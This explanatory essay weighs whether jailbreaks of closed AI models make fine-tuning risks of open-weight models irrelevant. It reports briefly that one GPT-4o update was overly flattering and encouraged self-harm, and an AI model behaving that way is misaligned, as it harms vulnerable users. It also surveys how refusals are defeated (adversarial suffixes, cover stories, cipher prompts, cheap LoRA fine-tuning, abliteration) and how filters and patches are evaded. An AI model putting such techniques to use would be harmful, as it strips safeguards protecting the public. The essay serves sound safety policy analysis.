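# Do jailbreaks make fine-tuning hazards irrelevant? The dispute over safeguards on open-weight AI models

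## What is the dispute about?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Developers usually train both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests.

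The dispute is about how much it matters that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Critics of open release consider this a serious hazard. Others object that users can already get closed models to drop their refusals with prompts called jailbreaks, so retraining adds little risk. The usual reply is that a company can repair a closed model but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

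Access to AI models ranges from closed to open, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lays out the steps in between. Some providers offer a model only through one application, and others also offer an API. OpenAI lets customers retrain GPT-5 on its own servers. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released the weights of Llama 4 and R1 for download, so they no longer control the only copies.

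### What each attack changes

A developer first trains a language model to predict enormous quantities of text. Most of what the model knows comes from this stage, including things the developer would rather it did not pass on. Refusal training later teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but mostly leaves that knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Because the ability is still there, both attacks only have to get past the refusal.

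A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. Some jailbreaks simply claim an innocent purpose for a harmful question. Others are odder, such as the strings of near-gibberish that Zou and colleagues generated by computer in 2023 and added to the end of requests.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by changing its weights. It trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, and each step adjusts the weights to make answers like those in the examples more likely. If the examples show compliance with harmful requests, the refusals fade, leaving a stripped model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) July 2024 report on open weights,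 puts the cost of stripping one of Meta's Llama 2 models at less than $200.

Closed models can be fine-tuned as well as jailbroken, because some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an API. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2024) reported that ten harmful examples were enough to make both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful prompts. With GPT-3.5, however, the customer never receives the altered weights, and OpenAI can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or delete the altered model afterwards.

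Providers also put server-side safeguards around their closed models, including input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues note that a user who has the model can trivially switch them off.

| Attack | What changes | Who can still intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak of a closed model | The input | The provider, by retraining the model, adding filters or closing the account |
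| Fine-tuning of a closed model through an API | Weights on the provider's servers | The provider, by screening the examples or deleting the altered model |
| Jailbreak of a downloaded model | The input | Only the person running the copy |
| Fine-tuning of a downloaded model | Weights in the attacker's copy | Hosting sites can remove shared copies; nobody can reach private ones |

### The objection

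Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Jailbreaks defeat the refusals of closed models.
2. A jailbreak gives an attacker what fine-tuning would give.
3. Jailbreaks will remain available.
4. So weights that anyone can fine-tune add little hazard.

Hardly anyone publicly endorses the unqualified claim that jailbreaks make fine-tuning hazards irrelevant. It appears mostly in texts that go on to respond to it, or after someone has demonstrated how easily fine-tuning works, when people ask why a criminal would bother modifying a model's weights if a plausible cover story gets the same thing out of a public chatbot.

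The closest signed version is in comments to NTIA from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group (CDT, 2024). CDT reviewed the previous year's research, in which fine-tuning on fewer than a hundred harmful examples had largely undone the safeguards of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Three families of jailbreak prompts had bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 75% of the time, and in another study, translating prompts into languages with little training data had worked on GPT-4 79% of the time. CDT said the fine-tuning results called into question whether fragile guardrails were "a key differentiating concern" between open and closed models.

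That claim is narrower than the objection's conclusion. Two models can have equally fragile refusals and still differ in what happens after those refusals break. CDT also thought that nobody had yet made the case that open models add substantial risk, but mainly because the research was limited.

Meta (2024), which was publishing its Llama weights at the time and had a stake in the answer, told NTIA that a closed approach "is not necessarily safer". It wrote that safeguards on an API are fallible, citing Zou and colleagues in a footnote, and that somebody might steal the weights. A thief would have everything a downloader has, but Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Meta's points show only that closed models can fail. For the objection to hold, closed models would have to fail about as badly as open ones, and for about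 as long.

The argument that jailbreaks make fine-tuning hazards irrelevant also assumes that a jailbreak works as well as a model whose safeguards have been stripped out by fine-tuning. There were reasons to doubt this as early as 2023. Computer-generated jailbreak strings often failed, and one that worked on one model did not reliably work on another. They could also spoil the answer, because the model sometimes treated stray words in the string as part of the request. And a provider can filter messages before they reach the model. A stripped model avoids these problems because its user can ask for harmful content directly.

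These are good points against gibberish strings but weaker ones against cover stories, which read like ordinary requests and are therefore hard to filter. How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what the attacker wants to do. If the task also has legitimate uses, such as writing code that an administrator might want as much as a thief, a provider can hardly block the cover story without also turning away honest users. Cover stories work less well when the request has to name something dangerous explicitly, such as a particular pathogen. More capable models may also detect more cover stories.

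Fine-tuning can also add what the developer left out of a model, whereas a jailbreak can only draw out what is already there. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans, according to a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted by NTIA.

Opponents of the objection tend to leave out that the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, which are less than a year behind according to Bengio and colleagues. This favours the objection, because a working jailbreak of a leading closed model may give an attacker better answers than an open model with its safeguards removed.

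### The reply

The reply can grant that closed models have jailbreaks. Its case rests on what happens next.

1. The provider of a closed model runs every copy, and so can repair the model, monitor its use and withdraw it.
2. A jailbreak of a closed model therefore works only until the provider notices and acts.
3. Nobody has that control over released weights, so nobody can patch, monitor or recall all the copies.
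4. So a release makes permanent a loss of safeguards that a provider could otherwise have reversed.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, told NTIA that a company behind an API can filter queries, restrict outputs, watch for misuse and revoke access. Even Meta and CDT, the two organizations closest to the objection, accept much of the reply. Meta conceded that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches". CDT noted that Microsoft had adjusted its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had blocked the user behind robocalls in Joe Biden's voice. CDT wrote that neither central patching nor enforcement after the fact is feasible with open models.

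Casper and colleagues offer a clearer comparison between two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The same year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better one but could not have replaced the copies already downloaded. The GPT-4o fault was not a jailbreak, so the case shows that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty model, but not how well companies fix jailbreaks.

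The weak spot in the reply is the step where the provider notices. Meta pointed out that a criminal who finds a hole in a closed model is unlikely to report it, which leaves detection entirely to the company. (Meta took this as an argument for openness, where many outsiders look for faults. It is a fair one, though what they find helps the next model more than the copies already downloaded.)

The claim that jailbreaks will remain available is also ambiguous. It could mean that a particular jailbreak will keep working, which a provider can disprove by repairing the model. Or it could mean that some jailbreak will always be available, even after any single repair. If an attacker who loses one prompt finds another the same afternoon, the repair has delayed him by only an afternoon. The reply succeeds only if repairs have a cumulative effect, with each making the next jailbreak harder to find,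 or slower or riskier to use.

Jailbreaking a closed model is risky for the attacker even when the company is slow to fix the weakness. The attacker uses the company's servers, possibly from an account with a name and a payment card attached, and the company can check its logs. Someone who runs a model at home with its safeguards stripped leaves no such trail. NTIA observes that adversaries can freely distribute a stripped model and that people look up jailbreaks online, but a provider can read the same websites and block the jailbreaks it finds.

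An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards stays available, but it does not get better unless somebody improves it. After a few years, it may be well behind what attackers can get by jailbreaking a current closed model. This is reassuring only if open releases stop, because attackers can keep stripping the safeguards from stronger models as developers publish them.

### Two comparisons

Much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how much risk fine-tuning adds to an open model, given that people can jailbreak it anyway. The second is how much risk a developer adds by releasing a model's weights instead of keeping it closed, given that people could jailbreak the closed model too.

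The objection may well be right about how fine-tuning compares with jailbreaking. Suppose a developer published a model with a perfect tamper-resistant safeguard, built into the weights and able to survive any amount of fine-tuning. (Casper and colleagues think this is out of reach, because fine-tuning with enough data can undo any model's safeguards.) Attackers could still try jailbreak prompts on their own copy for as long as they liked, with nobody watching, and any prompt that worked would keep working on that copy. In a report on open-weight models for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) list both fine-tuning and jailbreaking as ways around the safeguards of a model that nobody can recall. If the two attacks yield equally good answers from a model, fine-tuning it adds little to what attackers can get by jailbreaking it.

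But showing that jailbreaks make fine-tuning redundant on a downloaded model does not show that releasing the model was harmless, and if anything it weakens that case. The developer cannot fix a jailbreak in a downloaded copy or restore safeguards that someone has removed from one, so attackers have two permanent ways in when one would be enough. To conclude that the release was harmless, the objector must compare the open model with the same model behind an API, where the provider can still act. That comparison depends on how well providers act in practice.

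Open weights also affect the security of closed models, which complicates the comparison of decisions. NTIA notes that a jailbreak researchers developed on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, and Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones. Some of the jailbreaks that the objection relies on may therefore exist partly because of earlier open releases. An objector can correctly answer that those releases are irreversible and the jailbreaks will remain either way, but this is not an argument for releasing another model.

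### Two positions that fit neither side

In their 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar reject both sides' assumption that refusals were protecting anyone from determined attackers. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group with even a small budget can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open model, and research at the time suggested that this worked on closed models too. They argue that society has to assume that models without refusals exist, and should defend the places where attackers would use them, such as social media and software code.

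This sounds like the objection, but it hardly depends on jailbreaks, since fine-tuning alone is enough to make refusals useless against anyone serious. It also doesn't refute the reply, because the essay explicitly leaves out filtering by a separate model, one of the main safeguards that a provider can apply and a publisher of weights cannot enforce. The essay agrees with the reply about ordinary users, who will not install and modify a model themselves. It argues that chatbot products tend to be centralised, so their developers can scan for adversarial strings and block the people who send them. The essay also held that the open models of 2023 were already sufficient for disinformation and scams. That may well be right, but it does not apply to harms that need a more capable model than any yet released.

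For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, NTIA wrote that the "risk delta" between jailbreaking future closed models and augmenting open ones remained unclear. In the same chapter, it wrote that direct access to the weights makes safeguards easier to circumvent, and that the countermeasures available behind an API do not reliably work on open models. But it could not say how much difference this makes to someone trying to build a weapon. In July 2024, it found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than open sources on the internet did. That is less certain now. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

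## Does a jailbreak give an attacker as much as fine-tuning does?

The objection assumes that a jailbreak gives an attacker what fine-tuning would give. Researchers have tested this since 2023. The gap between the two attacks was wide at first but has since become small for some purposes.

### How often each attack works

The best-known early jailbreak comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They found their near-gibberish strings by attacking small open models, then tried the same strings on closed ones. These are their attack success rates on 388 harmful requests:

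| Closed model | Request alone | Request plus strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

The figures are out of date, and the scoring was lenient even at the time. The last column counts a request as answered if any one of several strings worked. For Google's PaLM 2, it was also enough for any one of eight replies to succeed. The best of the short strings had a success rate of only 47.4% on GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 refused almost everything.

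However, when one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, the model answered nearly all of them. An attacker who wants one particular answer could do the same.

Fine-tuning did not require such persistence. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200. The fine-tuned model refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a test set from Zou and colleagues. AdvBench was repetitive, with 24 requests that were slight variations on a single question, so they also wrote RefusalBench, a set of 783 requests. The original model refused 618 of those, while the fine-tuned one refused 3, or 4 according to a person who read every answer.

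They also tried a simple jailbreak on the original Llama 2 chat models, which still refused 30% to 50% of the AdvBench requests, while the fine-tuned versions refused none. But that jailbreak was a weak one. When Zou and colleagues optimised a string directly on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, it got the model to answer 84% of new requests. The early doubts about how reliably such strings work came from a small, preliminary check by Lermen and colleagues, who tested five strings on two models. The figures from Zou and colleagues are better evidence.

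### Why fine-tuning is so cheap

Lermen and colleagues could work on one GPU because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains only a tiny addition to the model. A language model consists largely of big grids of weights, called matrices. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x and turns it into another list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the entries in W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, that work alongside it:

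h = Wx + BAx

Here h is the new output. If W is a d × d matrix, then A is r × d and B is d × r, where r is much smaller than d. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands those back to d. If d is 8,000 and r is 16, W contains 64 million numbers, while A and B together contain 256,000, or 0.4% as many.

Lermen and colleagues also stored the frozen weights at reduced precision, so all 70 billion fit in 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory. After training, anyone with the weights can add BA to W permanently. The result is an ordinary model that answers ordinary questions, with no special prompt to find or maintain.

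### Are jailbroken answers worse?

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into a language with little training data, the kind of attack CDT had cited. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 with Scots Gaelic, but Souly and colleagues got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

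They built a test, StrongREJECT, that also grades the answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets the average of two grades between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing it is. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 forbidden requests. Most scored poorly, and the most effective overall scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Strings like Zou's still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models.

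Souly and colleagues tested whether the jailbreaks themselves were lowering the quality of the answers by giving the same prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in the other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless multiple-choice questions.

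Another of their results partly supports the objection. Scores rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 if an attacker tried every jailbreak and kept the best answer to each request. But that attacker has to recognise the best answer. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Someone who wants help with a problem they don't understand will find it harder to choose among 37 replies, unless they can test the replies by using them, as they often can with code.

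Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, compared jailbreaks with fine-tuning directly. They wanted questions that a model would refuse and whose answers they could check, so they taught Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, and then attacked those refusals. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that an attack costs:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

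The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions the model answered, so refusals don't inflate the tax. The tax reached 92% in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems, and a tax that high would reduce that to about one in thirteen. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, and so did one kind of jailbreak that fills a long prompt with examples. On the biology questions, though, that jailbreak got the model to answer less than 20% of the time.

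This was an easy test for fine-tuning, because the researchers undid an artificial refusal by training on ordinary questions and correct answers in the same subject. The loss of accuracy from jailbreaks was also smaller when they attacked real refusals. They reworded maths problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would treat them as harmful, and jailbreaks then reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy to jailbreaks as small ones, but newer evidence suggests that stronger models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's own models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with no limit on how long it could think, and only 2% under the most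 effective jailbreak. One likely reason for the difference from the Llama results is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher, which weak models often failed to decode.

Jailbreaking the best models now makes their answers to questions only slightly less accurate. That loss may not matter to an attacker who can choose between models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still got 87.3% right, against 74.2% for Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak. If the best model that an attacker can download is about as good as Sonnet 4.5, jailbreaking Opus 4.6 gets better answers than removing the safeguards from the open model, provided that the jailbreak gets past Anthropic's filters. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past them. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of jailbreaks on answers separately from whether they got past the filters, and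 used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Jailbreaks can weaken a model on long tasks, however. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals work through open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by 40% on average. A jailbreak may have to hide the user's purpose at every step of such a task, whereas someone using a model without refusals doesn't need to hide it. A more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better than the researchers did, so the true loss in performance could well be smaller.

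### Fine-tuning has a cost too

Lermen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning did not damage their model. It scored 0.63 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the original. But multiple-choice tests can miss damage that shows up when a model has to write.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models of several sizes on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the fine-tuned models answered up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. On open-ended trivia questions, though, another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller drops for larger models. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals barely reduced answer quality.

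*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples made them more compliant with harmful requests but somewhat less capable. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning can therefore both make answers worse, though stronger models seem to be less affected by either.

StrongREJECT scores allow a rough comparison. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open models and reports an average of 0.81 to 0.82 for straightforward harmful fine-tuning. That is somewhat higher than the score of the most effective single jailbreak in Souly's tests, and clearly lower than the score from picking the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request. The two studies tested different models, so the exact gap means little. An attacker who fine-tunes a model only has to do it once and can then ask anything directly, while one who relies on jailbreaks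 may have to search again for each request.

### Teaching a model something new

Fine-tuning can add to a model's abilities as well as unlock those it already has. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of fine-tuning and prompting as ways to bring an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, closer to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmful tasks. Both methods used the same kind of example answers. Fine-tuning on 5,000 of them closed 38.8% of the gap between the models. Putting examples in the prompt closed 17.5% at best, with 20 examples, and adding more brought no consistent gain. A prompt has limited room, and the researchers tested at most 50 examples.

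The result suggests that an attacker can teach a model much less through its input than through its weights, although a prompt full of examples is not the same as a jailbreak. More than half of the gap also remains, and an attacker with a reliable jailbreak for the stronger model would not need to close it.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how far such training could go. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker and tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which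 players break into practice systems.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. Gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored the same as gpt-oss or close to it.

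OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But few attackers could match its training methods, so the test is a reasonable estimate of the worst that anyone could have done with gpt-oss at the time. The result supports the objection in one respect, because in August 2025 an attacker with a working jailbreak of o3 could have had a more capable assistant than one who had retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's own resources. However, the test covered only gpt-oss. It doesn't show what fine-tuning could do to a future open model that starts closer to the danger level, where a little extra training could matter much more, or to specialised models such as Evo, the DNA model that somebody fine-tuned on genetic sequences from viruses.

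### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

The best recent evidence for the objection comes from attacks on open models. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed two tamper-resistant safeguards without any fine-tuning, succeeding in 16% to 96% of cases depending on the model and the test. Attackers who only want to remove a model's refusals don't need to fine-tune it if a simpler method works.

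The simpler method also works on newer open models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), researchers removed refusals from models including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 by editing the weights directly, a method called abliteration. A classifier judged 75.1% of the answers that were no longer refusals to be harmful. Because the rest were not, counting refusals alone overstates what an attacker gets from an abliterated model, as it does with jailbreaks.

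These results make fine-tuning look less distinctive as an attack, but they don't make open weights look safer. Kuo and colleagues combined two techniques, one that edits the weights and one that needs unusual control over the model's input. On the defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the input technique alone raised the success rate by less than ten percentage points, and editing the weights accounted for most of the increase. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use both techniques. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private and can also deny customers the extra control over the input.

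## Can the provider of a closed model fix jailbreaks?

A provider that discovers a jailbreak can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, ban the accounts that use the jailbreak, or withdraw the model. Some of these measures help mainly against jailbreaks the provider already knows about.

| Response | Against a known jailbreak | Against a new one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the model | Usually stops that prompt and close variants | Helps if the new jailbreak resembles the old ones |
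| Filter inputs and outputs | Blocks it without changing the model | An output filter may catch the harmful answer even if the prompt is unfamiliar |
| Ban accounts | Removes the people caught using it, until they open new accounts | May catch someone whose failed attempts attract attention |
| Withdraw or roll back the model | Ends it, for honest users too | Ends it, if the provider knows there is a problem |

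### Retraining and filtering

Developers retrain a model against jailbreaks by attacking it themselves and training it to refuse the requests that got through. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that this training had improved, but that attackers routinely devised new attacks that worked on new models.

Filters are easier to change because they are separate from the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote rules about which content to allow, used a language model to generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trained two filters on them. One filter reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

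Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, that got the model to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unfiltered model would. A later version was practical to run, raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and using about 24% more computing power. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

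Anthropic has kept revising the filters. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers looked for weaknesses in several versions before release. An improved design followed in January 2026. That summer, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model, though he also quoted a report that perfect resistance "may be impossible".

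An output filter gives a provider some protection against new jailbreaks, because an attacker can phrase a question in many ways but the answer still has to contain the dangerous information. The filter might miss that information, though, if a strong model and its user communicate in a language or code that the weaker filter can't decode.

An attacker therefore has to do more than get past a model's refusals. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny, posted what he said was a bypass of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that its filters were separate from the refusals, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between filters and refusals is real. Many published attack success rates measure how often an attack overcame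 refusals in a model running without such filters.

A provider may need only one example to block a whole family of jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained an input filter on the results. This reduced the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of strategies less similar to the examples by a factor of more than 15.

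The provider still has to see that first example, and Meta's point about criminals keeping quiet applies here. Anthropic has tried to address this by paying rewards for universal jailbreaks and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. It lists both among its safeguards, along with several options for responding quickly. The rewards and monitoring make Anthropic more likely to learn of a jailbreak in circulation, but someone who finds one and uses it alone may go unnoticed for much longer.

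### How much harder jailbreaking has become

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks models in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long AISI's experts took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a jailbreak that nobody had used before. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

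That is an increase of about 40 times, but it comes from two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attack team, gave a less flattering comparison in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), in which jailbreaks took five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But AISI's report adds that poorly defended closed models were compromised about as quickly as open ones. For those models, the objection currently holds, though their providers could defend them better.

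FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a broader comparison in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four closed models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 chosen by an expert.

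| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's own tools. They are not market prices, and the figure for the two strongest models is only a statistical lower bound. According to the technical report behind the ranking, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), the test used fixed prompts and excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which tend to work better on well-defended models. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample, so FAR.AI may have undercounted.

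Even so, the gap between the models is too large for measurement error to explain. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. FAR.AI reached a similar view, because other companies already had working defences against every class of attack that succeeded in its tests.

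Changing a model's settings sometimes makes it harder to jailbreak. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 closed models, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by 45 percentage points.

An attacker can choose among several providers and needs only one whose model is capable enough and badly defended. Making one company's model cost $14,000 to break doesn't protect anyone if a model of similar ability costs $58 to break, and a repair at OpenAI doesn't stop a jailbreak of Grok. This is probably the best argument the objection has left, since the reply covers only what a single provider can do. However, it still concerns repairs that companies have neglected and could make later.

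### Why a patched jailbreak comes back

Providers do fix weaknesses that testers report. OpenAI and Google changed their models after FAR.AI reported weaknesses, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But after a provider blocks one prompt, the trick behind it often still works in others. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched well-known jailbreaks, so they adapted the ideas behind those jailbreaks instead of copying them word for word.

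Their results for two versions of Grok show that a repair can work in one subject and not in others. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, also showed no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, but AISI had already broken its hacking safeguards with six hours' work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in AISI's test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

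According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's safety documentation, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

Automated attacks have also broken published defences. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

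Bengio and colleagues found some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them, which would weaken the reply. But their main example is poisoned training data, where an attacker plants documents for a model to learn from, and it provides little evidence about jailbreaks of finished models. Their figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts inputs to circumvent safeguards, are more relevant. Success rates had fallen slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

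So finding a new jailbreak usually takes more work after the provider patches an old one, but a patch seldom ends jailbreaks altogether. The work can rise from ten minutes with a public trick to seven hours of original work by an expert, which puts jailbreaks out of reach for many people who might have tried one on impulse. The added work does much less to stop a government or a criminal group that can pay for expertise, and once someone shares a working jailbreak, others can use it without any skill until the provider blocks it.

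AI companies now treat jailbreaks as recurring flaws to be ranked by how serious they are. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed severity ratings like those for software vulnerabilities.

### Making failed attempts costly

A safeguard that rarely fails can still fail if an attacker keeps trying. The security company Gray Swan tests how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

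1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts, and one with a 5.7% rate after about 12. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures but may also keep hitting the same filter. In Cisco's tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time with several messages in one conversation.

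Account bans could make a difference here, because someone who tries fifty times to get help with chemical weapons gives the provider fifty chances to notice. Some methods need far more attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers sending a system thousands of automated questions and prompts before its safeguards failed. A stranger who did that from an ordinary account would presumably attract attention, whereas AISI works with the companies and has little reason to fear a ban. AISI's jailbreak times may therefore make jailbreaking look easier than it is for a criminal who has to avoid detection.

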